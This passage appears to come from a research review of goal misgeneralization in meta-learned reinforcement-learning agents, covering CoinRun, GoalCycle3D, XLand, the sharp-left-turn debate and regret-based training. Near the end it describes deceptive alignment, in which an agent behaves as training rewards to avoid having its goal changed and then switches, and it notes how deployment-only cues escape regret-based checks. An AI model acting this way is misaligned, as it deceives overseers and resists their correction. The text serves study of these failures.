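An agent can achieve a proxy goal more often than the intended one. Opening a chest always requires a key, so an agent collects at least as many keys as it opens chests, and in training almost every key was useful. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Earlier work they cite found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. In that case, the proxy helps during training and does harm only when conditions change.

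A proxy can also depend on features that are easier for the network to learn. An agent can run right without any concept of a coin, but to seek the coin it has to recognize a small object against varied backgrounds and work out how to reach it.

Both reasons are easier to apply after an experiment than before it. A person might guess that "right" is simpler than "coin", but probably wouldn't guess that an agent would tell a line from its surroundings by the green grid alone. Shah and colleagues say that their framework does not predict whether training will yield the intended goal or another one, only that either can happen, depending on the network's built-in tendencies and chance.

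### An agent that follows the wrong leader

Most of these environments were built to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues make this point about many of their own examples. One exception is an agent that DeepMind developed for another purpose, which is also the agent in this literature most similar to the XLand agents. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent that could learn from a demonstration on the spot.

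They trained it in GoalCycle3D, a simulated 3D space with generated terrain and obstacles. As in XLand, each task combines a world, a game and other players. The game is to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that the program draws at random. The first sphere visited gives +1, whichever it is. After that, each correct sphere gives +1 and each wrong one gives −1. The reverse of the hidden order also counts as correct, so with five spheres a random guess is right one time in twelve. The agent can find the order by trial and error or by watching a bot that follows it.

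Like the networks of Duan and colleagues, this meta-learned agent has a memory and receives its own past rewards as input. During training, the bot left and returned at random, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. The agent got no reward for following the bot, though an additional training signal taught it to predict the bot's position. When trained without a bot, the same kind of agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

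The finished agent follows very well. In each of 1,000 tests, Bhoopchand and colleagues showed it one of the two correct directions, and every complete cycle it made went in that direction. It could repeat the route long after the bot had gone, even in some worlds outside its training range. According to the 2022 preprint *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, it could also follow a bot whose movements were half noise, though it had met no such bot in training.

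Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They used five spheres in worlds 32 metres square, ran 100 random seeds for each type of partner, and kept the partner present throughout. The intended behaviour was to follow at first, notice the penalties and start exploring. Instead, the agent kept following, collected one penalty after another, and scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent usually gets by doing nothing or moving at random. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place. This capability failure hurt its score much less.

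The original researchers, Bhoopchand and colleagues, had seen the same weakness. In their preprint, a bot led correctly for 900 steps and then started to go wrong, and the agent went wrong with it. They also had a bot demonstrate a wrong route and then leave, after which the agent repeated the route alone. They call this "objective misgeneralisation" and find it unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. They propose training with a mixture of reliable and unreliable partners, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

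The result matters for meta-learned agents because this one failed even though it had access to reward. It observed the penalties but had not learned to treat them as evidence that its partner was wrong, because nothing in training required it to check whether a partner was reliable.

It is less clear that the fault lies in the agent's goal. The behaviour fits the goal "follow the partner", but it also fits the goal "collect reward" combined with a fixed belief that partners are always right. That belief was practically true in training, so an agent that started from the training probabilities would give almost no weight to the possibility of a bad partner, and a few penalties might not change that. Either way, the agent acts capably towards the wrong end, which is all that the behavioural definitions consider. The difference matters for inner alignment because the second agent would have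 the right objective and a mistaken view of its situation.

This agent may also not meet the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it could not solve the task at all without a bot, so it may not have known how to explore once it stopped following one. A version trained only in a small, empty world with four spheres learned to find the order alone by testing guesses against its rewards. The more broadly trained agent had less opportunity to become independent because its training program kept making the worlds harder to keep demonstrations useful. Quick tuning might have brought out the missing skill, but Shah and colleagues' experiment did not include any.

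A brief literature search found no test of goal misgeneralization in the XLand agents or the Adaptive Agent, though one may exist. The GoalCycle3D result cannot substitute for such a test, because its agent has to infer what earns reward from a partner or from experience. The agents in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the paper that introduced XLand, are told which goals to follow. The GoalCycle3D result does show that an agent meta-learned across a large generated task space can competently follow a partner and incur penalties, even when it can observe its reward.

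## Whether capabilities generalize further than goals

An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level still has its skills but does not pursue the intended goal. Some AI safety researchers expect capable systems to usually fail this way. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system at some point becomes competent far outside its training distribution, but the alignment it showed in training does not carry over. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues roughly the opposite.

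The thesis is that, outside training, an agent stays competent in a wider range of situations than those in which it pursues the intended goal. Soares adds that the difference grows once capabilities start to generalize well. Part of the thesis is true by Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts a system as pursuing a goal only if it does the corresponding task well. Under that definition, an agent can't pursue the intended goal where it isn't competent. The disagreement is about how often agents stay competent but lose the intended goal, and whether this becomes more common as agents improve.

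### Why skills might carry over further

Finding a path, remembering where things are and predicting how objects move help an agent reach almost any goal, so almost any training task rewards these skills. Soares compares good reasoning and planning to a well that many different training runs slide into. A system can use these abilities to pursue many different goals, and no comparable well pulls it towards the one its designers intended. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, adds that a model can still gain skills when the training set-up contains mistakes. If engineers wanted a model to memorize weather data but accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still gain knowledge.

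Real-world results also correct an agent's mistakes after training. In the essay's example, a model habitually starts the answer to nearly every logarithm problem with a 2. When a bridge simulation that depends on one of these answers gives bad results, a model that wants the simulation to work has a reason to look for the error. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "reality hits back" for this kind of correction.

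A wrong goal doesn't produce failures of this kind. Suppose a model learned to value both seeming nice and making people depend on it. If it noticed the second desire, it might drop it, keep both, or drop the desire to seem nice instead. It would choose by its current values, and it couldn't learn from a failed simulation which desire its trainers had wanted.

Ngo and colleagues describe a planning agent in which skill and goal are easy to tell apart. Its transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. Its reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts how much reward a situation brings. The agent uses both models to choose the sequence of actions with the most predicted reward. A better transition model usually makes the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better transition model can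 lead to worse outcomes, because the agent gets better at reaching situations that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

For example, suppose a safe option is worth 1, both to the designers and under the agent's reward model. Another outcome is worth −5 to the designers but 3 under the reward model, and a failed attempt to reach it is worth 0 by both measures. With a crude transition model, the agent finds only a plan with a 20 per cent chance of reaching that outcome. The plan scores 0.6, so the agent takes the safe option. With a better transition model, it finds a plan that works 90 per cent of the time. This plan scores 2.7, so the agent follows it, and the expected value for the designers drops from 1 to −4.5.

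The calculation assumes that the reward model is wrong and stays wrong. How likely that is depends on whether anything corrects goals. Soares and Yudkowsky claim that nothing does, and their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and humans went on to land on the Moon, but they also invented condoms. Byrnes reports a reply from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who argue that evolution has done rather well, since humans have not gone extinct and most still want children.

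Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares training to learning within a lifetime, and the genome to the code that programmers write. This objection is weaker for memory-based meta-RL, where the outer loop sets the weights somewhat as evolution set the genome. But the outer loop adjusts the weights according to which actions worked, while natural selection acts on whole organisms. Evolution shows that skills can generalize further than the target of an outer process, but a single disputed case is weak evidence of how often this will happen in trained agents.

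### Learning that continues in memory

Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment. A meta-learned agent keeps learning through its memory after its weights stop changing, so it can become more competent in a situation that training never covered, while an objective stored in its weights stays the same.

The planning program that counts lamp flashes instead of rewards is a simple example. Suppose the lamp now lights up at one of the three doors without the reward, chosen at random. The program tries a new door in each trial until it finds the lamp, then keeps returning to that door.

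| Trial | Chance that the lamp lights up | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% |
| 4 and later | 100% | 0% |

As the program improves by its own standard with every trial, its performance by the designers' standard gets worse. A program that opened doors at random would still find the reward in a quarter of its trials.

This kind of learning is limited because the agent loses what it has learned when the episode ends. Byrnes describes a similar limit in the language models publicly available in early 2025. After training, they could build up new knowledge only within their context window, the text they could take in at once, and he considers this far more limited than changing the weights.

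Training also shapes how the agent learns, and that way of learning may not work in new situations. The belief-table program can't recover when the reward moves to another door, and the GoalCycle3D agent kept following a bad leader while its penalties accumulated. Both systems had the evidence but no learning rule that could use it. Yudkowsky's point about reality hitting back is therefore weaker for meta-learned agents than it first seems, since their false beliefs can persist too.

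Agents that learn for longer could also change their own circumstances. Byrnes argues that people developed science and technology by generating ideas, selecting the ones that worked and building on them. This gave them options their ancestors never had, such as ice cream and video games, and their existing desires then led to unexpected behaviour. He calls this a self-generated distribution shift. In early 2025 he thought public AI models could not yet run this cycle to any significant degree, but he expected later ones to do so.

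### When the agent infers its objective

The argument changes if an agent works out its objective from experience. An agent that has to discover whether red or blue doors give reward may guess wrong, but its mistake is a false belief, which it can correct within a few trials if it can see its reward. Further learning then improves its goal along with its skills.

This works only if the agent gets evidence about its goal in deployment and its weights contain a sound method for using that evidence. If the method is to treat whatever a partner does as correct, more time with a bad partner won't help. The Goodfire essay makes a similar point about the suggestion that a model could come to want whatever its trainers want it to want. The trainers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires.

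Designers may find a faulty method of inference easier to deal with than a faulty goal, because they can test one method across many tasks instead of checking a separate goal for each. They would still need test tasks on which sound and unsound methods lead to different behaviour.

### What XLand's successes and failures suggest

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, a goal is a formula built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while being near a yellow one. The agent receives the formula as an input and gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the formula is true, but it doesn't observe this reward. The team trained several generations of agents. The final agent earned some reward in every held-out test task that humans could do, and it could play Capture the Flag without having trained on it.

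These results show that competence can generalize to new games, but not that it generalizes further than the goal. To play an unfamiliar game well, the agent has to act on a new formula roughly as the designers meant it, so its skills and its handling of the goal must both have generalized. The claim that it scored in every such task is also weaker than it sounds, because a task counts if the agent collects any reward in 900 steps, which it could sometimes do by luck.

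Soares anticipated successes of this kind. He imagines a team that trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments, gives them objectives in English and finds them easy to direct. He thinks this would be little evidence about what happens after the sharp left turn. His prediction is therefore hard to test on present systems, and he admits that people who doubt it will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

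According to the Alignment Newsletter, the XLand agents could build a ramp to reach a higher level, but they often failed to use ramps to cross gaps and generally couldn't build more than one ramp. They also struggled with cooperative games that involved following another player if they had not seen those games in training.

In the same newsletter, Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argues that, as a rough rule, a trained model handles changes in a feature only if that feature varied during training. He predicted that the agents would fail in environments that looked much different from XLand, and on goals that XLand's formulas couldn't express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other. In his view, the agents had learned general strategies for one class of games, not for solving problems in general.

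Shah's rule would also explain CoinRun, where the obstacles varied in training but the coin's position didn't. On this account, skills generalize further than goals only when designers vary the demands on skills more than they vary the goal.

### A failure of skill, belief or goal

An agent that doesn't cross a gap may be unable to place the ramp, may not realize that a ramp can bridge a gap, or may be pursuing something on its own side. Only the last would be a goal failure, and we would then expect to see the agent competently doing something else. The newsletter reports no such behaviour in the ramp tasks, so a lack of skill or understanding is the more natural explanation.

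The way the researchers chose training tasks may have contributed. They used a task only if the agent was already likely to do better on it than a random policy. In one setting they describe, the agent had to beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten sample episodes. The filter removed tasks that were too hard to learn from, but it could also have removed tasks that needed a skill the agent never showed, such as building two ramps in a row.

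Some failures are harder to classify because several different causes would produce the same behavior. Suppose an agent was trained in worlds where it could always climb back out of a hole. It now sees a purple sphere on the far side of a deep pit, walks straight towards it, falls in and can't get out. It might not know how to find the way round. It might believe that it can climb out, as it always could before. Or its inner objective might reward getting closer to the sphere at each step, even when the direct approach means never reaching it.

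Designers could run a further test on an agent with memory across trials, such as the Adaptive Agent, by putting it back in the same world several times within an episode. If it fell because of a false belief, it should learn to avoid the pit, but if it values getting closer, it may keep walking in even after it has learned what will happen. An agent with a poor learning rule might also keep falling in, so designers would have to check separately that it can learn from similar accidents when its goal isn't in question.

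### The case that goals carry over further

Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. When developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward model that scores its outputs is often a small addition to a much larger network. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Millidge also thinks that uncertainty is less of a problem for judging than for acting. A cautious judge can assume that unfamiliar outcomes are bad, whereas an agent must explore and guard against uncertainty in the right way. Byrnes illustrates the view with the example that he can oppose super-plagues without knowing how to make one.

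XLand seems to fit this account. Seeing whether a purple sphere is near a yellow one is much easier than moving it there across a gap. The researchers also trained part of the agent's network to predict which of the relations in its goal currently hold. If an agent can recognize its goal in places it can't reach, its understanding of the goal generalizes further than its skills.

But a system can recognize a goal without pursuing it. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest value estimates just before the wall, and the actor kept running through it. Soares likewise puts little weight on a language model's ability to answer moral questions well, because the answers don't show what the model will act on. He and Millidge are partly discussing different things, since Millidge is mainly concerned with what a system can judge and Soares with what determines its actions.

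When an agent plans with an explicit reward model, its judgements determine its actions, and Millidge considers it trivial to make such an agent plan for a specific goal. He says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in the parts of an agent that act without planning. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find and exploit the model's errors. The XLand agents' networks choose actions without a built-in planner, so Millidge's argument is least secure for the kind of agent discussed here.

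Another objection to Soares is that training corrects goals too. Whenever a proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour on a training task, an agent that follows the proxy loses reward. Instructions and feedback can still provide information about the goal after training. The Goodfire essay answers that trainers have to engineer this information deliberately, whereas physics and logic correct an agent's skills almost everywhere. It adds that human feedback may reward the wrong thing, such as agreeableness over sincerity. XLand largely avoids this kind of reward misspecification because a program checks the formula against the state of the simulated world. But even an exact reward can correct a proxy only on tasks where following the proxy reduces the agent's reward.

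Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people stay involved as an AI system discovers new options, they can keep telling it what they want, and a general motive to be helpful may be enough. If the system works alone for a long time, it has to rely on its existing motives when it meets options nobody considered during training. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, although he suggests some approaches that might work. In XLand, an attempt lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes in real time, so designers can intervene often. They would have far fewer chances with an agent that kept learning for weeks.

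## Whether broader training produces the intended goal

Training on a wide enough range of tasks might penalize every proxy and leave only the intended goal. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that broader training also makes a learned optimizer more likely, whether or not its objective is the intended one.

### Why varied tasks might favour search

The training algorithm can build ready-made rules for good actions into the weights, or the trained network can search for a good action when it is given a task. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more worthwhile as the tasks become more varied, because the rules have to work for every task in the distribution, while a search only has to solve the current one.

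They illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The training algorithm has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still in the running. It spends f(x) of this budget on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching by itself on each task. It divides the rest among the N kinds of task, so each task benefits from a total of

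(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the x that maximizes this total. For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of task (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total per task | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are ten kinds of task, but with a thousand, the whole budget goes into building the search, and each task gets ten times as much optimization as it would from fixed rules.

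Their second argument, about compression, is that training tends to favour simple networks over complicated ones. A general method for solving mazes is simpler than a list of every turn in a long maze, so if the pressure towards simplicity is strong enough, training could produce a search procedure even from a single maze. The effect should be greatest where tasks differ in detail but share a structure, as chess positions do. Memory should help too, because a network that can store intermediate results can spread a long calculation over many steps. The meta-learned agents discussed here have memory and are trained on varied tasks of this kind.

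The toy model depends heavily on the assumption that every kind of task needs its own policy. A program can generate billions of mazes that an agent could solve by always following the left-hand wall. Those mazes would count as one kind of task, so the model would predict very little search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N, the number of kinds of task, is vague because an environment can keep the same broad features while its details change at random. We therefore can't infer much about how strongly XLand favours search from the number of tasks it can generate.

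Training may also fail to find a search procedure even when one would be useful, because it changes the weights in small steps and a partial search procedure may be no better than none. Fixed rules have a further advantage if the network has little time to compute each action. No experiment supports the argument, and one result already described suggests the opposite. Bhoopchand and colleagues' broadly trained agent depended completely on its leader, while the version trained in one small, empty world learned to test guesses for itself.

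### Keeping the tasks narrow

If variety makes learned optimizers more likely, designers could train on less varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many separate AI services, each for a restricted task, which together could do the work of a single general system. They also think learned optimizers are less likely on tasks that don't involve predicting people, because a network that can model how a person plans might reuse the same mechanism to plan for itself.

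Narrow training conflicts with the purpose of agents like the Adaptive Agent, which is to cope with unfamiliar tasks. The suggestion also works only if the collection of narrow services can compete with a general system, since developers may not accept worse performance. A narrow task also doesn't rule out search, as the example of the single long maze shows.

Narrow training also gives the agent less information about its goal. An agent trained in a single maze can't distinguish "find the cheese" from "go to this spot". It would probably be too incompetent elsewhere to pursue either goal. That makes it safer in a sense, but only because its skills are limited, and its goal remains just as uncertain.

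### Variety in the levels and variety in the goal

The agent that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 different levels. Langosco and colleagues conclude that this variety was not enough and that a different kind was needed. They trained more CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels, which is 2,000 in a set of 100,000, was enough to make the agents much better at going for the coin in the tests, and larger shares helped further.

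Those levels are disambiguating tasks, in which two candidate goals require visibly different behaviour. The other 98,000 levels could improve the agent's skills but could not train it to prefer the coin over running right.

The maze experiment shows that some disambiguating tasks are much more informative than others. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because a small region rules out "go to the exact corner" but not "go to the corner, then look for cheese nearby". An agent with the second goal does well in training but fails when the cheese is on the other side of the maze.

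Adding variety can also create new proxies. Hubinger and colleagues expect more complex environments to contain more proxies and to make them more useful. A proxy saves an agent from working out how each action affects a distant goal. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain. Training in a richer world may therefore favour proxies in some respects, even as it provides more tasks that expose them.

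When training doesn't settle the goal, the agent's choices may still be consistent. Brown and Young gave their agents a new maze in every episode, but each maze contained only one object, the current goal. They then tested 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. They scored every object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90 per cent of the pairs held back from the scoring. Nothing in training had rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects. Varying the mazes didn't determine which objects the agents preferred, and the features most salient to the networks, particularly the shape of the cross, strongly influenced those preferences.

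### When a proxy costs too little to matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how rare disambiguating levels can be before training stops usefully discouraging pursuit of a proxy goal. They scale returns to run from 0 to 1 and sort levels into two groups. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A distinguishing level is a disambiguating level in which at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than some amount C short of the best return under the intended goal.

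Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Real training never reaches the optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this condition but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its return is more than βC below the best.

The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy everywhere. The policy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns run from 0 to 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.

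Suppose that 0.5 per cent of training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and that training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.005 on average in training, so it meets the stopping criterion. If every deployment level distinguishes the two goals, and pursuing the proxy lowers the return there by more than 0.8, training will have accepted an agent that fails in deployment.

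If 2 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing, with the same loss in each, the proxy-seeker would lose more than 0.016 in training and would no longer pass. A policy that pursued the proxy in only some of those levels could still pass. Even if 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, a policy could pursue the proxy in about one in eight of them, losing about 0.8 each time, and stay within 0.01 of the best average.

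The theorem proves that a proxy-seeking policy can pass, but not that training will find it. The policy that training finds depends on the network and the algorithm, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model either.

### Choosing levels by regret

Designers could raise the share of distinguishing levels if they knew which levels those were, but that would require knowing the proxy in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using regret instead. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best possible return there and the policy's own return:

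G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A policy's regret on a level is the highest expected return V that any policy π′ could get there, minus the policy's own expected return. A policy that pursues a proxy goal has high regret in exactly those levels where it earns far less than it would by pursuing the intended goal. To find these levels, the designers set up an adversary that searches for the mix of levels on which the current policy has the most regret. Training then aims for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, called the minimax expected regret policy.

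The second theorem states that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels drawn from the same space. It assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle act perfectly in every level, which makes the minimum zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mix, and no deployment mix from that space can give it a higher average regret.

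| Policy in the example | Average loss in training | Average loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the proxy everywhere | At most 0.005 | More than 0.8 |
| Within 0.01 of minimax regret | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 |

The proxy-seeker fails the regret test because the adversary can choose distinguishing levels every time, which raises the proxy-seeker's regret from at most 0.005 to more than 0.8.

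An adversary that selected for low returns instead of high regret would not work as well, because it could choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so an agent can learn nothing from them. They also have zero regret, so a regret-based adversary discards them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low returns, unsolvable mazes made up around 80 per cent of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels it drew on.

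### Tests in three environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three sets of generated mazes, each 13 squares by 13:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse should find the cheese, and the proxy is the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is a dish that usually has the cheese on it.
- In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

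They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with further runs at 0 and 100 per cent, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Agents trained this way misgeneralized until levels where the intended goal and the proxy differ made up about 10 per cent of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. The failing agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy, so they had not simply lost their skills.

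These thresholds don't carry over to other environments. The network received six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers gave it one copy of each, all the methods became fairly robust, even at small shares. Longer training also helped a little. At a share of 0.1 per cent, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level most regret-based methods reached in 200 million. The improvement fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum and so reduce ε.

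The researchers tested two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could make new distinguishing levels from existing ones but not from ordinary levels.

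In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods still worked when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the generator's levels, a share at which domain randomization failed. Some also worked at lower shares. The adversaries had found these rare levels and used them far more often than the generator produced them. However, when the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, some agents did badly at certain positions even though they had learned to find the cheese in most others.

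The results also depended on how the adversary estimated regret. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return on each level, which the researchers found with a program that solved the level. In Keys and Chests, this meant comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect items. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

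Few realistic tasks have such a program. The alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current average return with the highest return achieved so far on that level. This worked reasonably well in the two cheese environments but failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so an agent that collects too many keys is unlikely to get a high return by chance. If it could open three chests but has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is zero, and the adversary does not select the level where correction is most needed.

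### What this suggests about the Adaptive Agent

The Adaptive Agent's training also ranks tasks by estimated regret, but that doesn't mean it has the second theorem's protection. The mouse agents had no memory and could not learn within an episode, so any conclusion drawn from them about the Adaptive Agent is an inference.

The ranking should help to some extent. If following a proxy loses the agent a lot of reward on a task, and the estimate reflects that loss, training will select the task more often than random sampling would. But nobody has a program that can compute the best possible return on every XLand task. An estimate based on the agent's own record would have the same weakness as the one in Keys and Chests, since an agent that has always followed the proxy may never have recorded a higher return.

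The guarantee is also weaker for an agent that can't see everything about its task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that such an agent may have some regret that no policy could avoid. If the worst mix of tasks has more unavoidable regret than the deployment mix, the difference adds to the loss the theorem allows.

In the four-door example, an agent that knew where the reward was would collect 10 rewards in ten trials, while the best agent that has to search for it collects 8.5 on average. Its unavoidable regret is 1.5, or 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the generator also makes tasks in which a sign marks the right door, so unavoidable regret is zero. A policy could lose 0.15 in these tasks by following a proxy without raising its worst-case regret, so minimax training would not penalize the proxy. If training stopped within 0.01 of the minimum, the policy could lose up to 0.16.

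This problem probably applies to the Adaptive Agent because it has to explore to learn unfamiliar tasks. Ranking tasks by regret could also keep selecting those that require a lot of exploration over those that would correct a proxy. The researchers point to a refinement that keeps reducing regret elsewhere once the worst case can't improve, but they did not test it.

### Levels that training never reaches

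Regret-based training needs a reward function that is correct in rare levels as well as common ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but concede that a reward function may be wrong in those rare levels. If it is, the adversary could make the problem worse, because a level that rewards unwanted behaviour the agent has not yet learned would have high regret, and the agent would get extra practice in exploiting the flawed reward.

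The level-generation process also has to be able to produce distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained only ordinary levels and ACCEL's changes could not move the cheese from its usual place, the adversary had no distinguishing levels to find. When the changes could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even though the original generator never made a distinguishing level.

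A designer can add such a change only if they think to vary the right feature of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. In deployment, it finds that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. If the training generator never makes rooms with plants or another tempting source of dirt, an adversary using that generator could not expose this goal.

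The number of possible wrong goals grows quickly as the intended goal becomes more complex. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a goal's length in bits to measure how easily training reaches it. If the intended goal took 20 bits to write down, about a million goals would be shorter. One task might rule out many of them, so training may not need a million such tasks. But it does need at least one task that rules out each shorter goal that fits the rest of the training.

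For some pairs of goals, the training world contains no such task. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for the lamp. An agent that values pressing the button and one that values the light both press the button as often as they can. The delay lets the agent work out that the reward comes from the lamp, but the reward can't favour one goal over the other while both lead to the same actions.

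Knowing what earns reward would not necessarily change what the agent wants. Hubinger and colleagues expect that long training on diverse tasks would eventually lead a learned optimizer to represent the training objective fully, but it could represent that objective as a fact about the world while keeping a different one as its own. In their example, an agent wants to reach corner B, but training rewards reaching corner A. The agent will run five times, and training can change its weights only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, which they call deceptive alignment, it will reach B three times.

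Deceptive alignment requires an agent that cares about what happens after its weights change, understands what training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end. Standard meta-RL does little to directly encourage the first condition. It rewards an agent for giving up something in one trial to do better in later trials of the same episode, but not for sacrifices that benefit later episodes. Hubinger and colleagues likewise consider such long-range objectives most plausible when the training tasks require planning across episodes.

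Low worst-case regret would still limit a deceptive agent. If the agent switched goals on a cue the generator could produce, the adversary could include that cue in training, and the switch would show up as regret. The second theorem offers no protection if the cue appears only in deployment.

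## Agents that receive their goal as an input

Designers who can't rule out every proxy by varying the tasks can also tell the agent what to pursue. The XLand agents and the Adaptive Agent both receive a description of their current goal at every step. An agent that simply does what the description specifies seems to have no goal of its own that could be wrong.

### The goal-conditioned policy

A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal g as part of its input, alongside what it observes:

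aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ, g)

The agent draws its action aₜ from probabilities that depend on g and on hₜ, the history of its observations so far. A program calculates the reward from the same g, and training pushes up the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r_g(s₁) + γr_g(s₂) + γ²r_g(s₃) + …]

The training objective averages performance over all the goals and worlds in the task distribution, so a single network has to learn to act on many different goals.

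In XLand, a goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of relations that must all hold at the same time. The reward program described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* gives each relation a value of 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. It takes the lowest value within each option, then the highest of those results:

r_g(s) = max over options (min over the relations in that option)

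Suppose the goal g is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent while near a yellow sphere". An agent is standing near the yellow sphere with empty hands and an opponent in view. The first option scores min(0, 1) = 0 and the second scores min(1, 1) = 1, so the agent's reward is max(0, 1) = 1.

Training on many goals has an advantage over training on one, because designers can put the same agent in the same world with a different goal g, and the reward will penalize any preference that ignores g. The mouse that learned to go to the corner never lost any reward by doing so. But if the goal is equally often a purple, a yellow or a black object, an agent that always heads for the purple one will be wrong two times in three. Designers can also read and rewrite g. On this view, an agent that does something unwanted has either received a badly written goal or lacks the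 skill to achieve a good one.

The argument assumes that the agent interprets g as its designers do. It also assumes that g itself, rather than something that always accompanied g in training, guides the agent, and that nothing else in the weights competes with g.

### Four things the agent may have learned

Suppose g is "put the black pyramid near the yellow sphere". At least four kinds of agent could have learned to do this reliably.

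| Kind of agent | What it has learned | Where it would differ from a faithful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | To satisfy g as the designers read it | |
| Near-miss | To satisfy a slightly different reading, such as "near something yellow" | A world with a yellow cube closer than the sphere |
| Reward-seeking | To raise the reward signal, which satisfying g has always done | A world where something else raises the signal |
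| Conditional | To follow g unless another learned preference interferes, such as avoiding other players | A task where it has to take the sphere from someone |

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, so an agent in training may fit all four descriptions at once.

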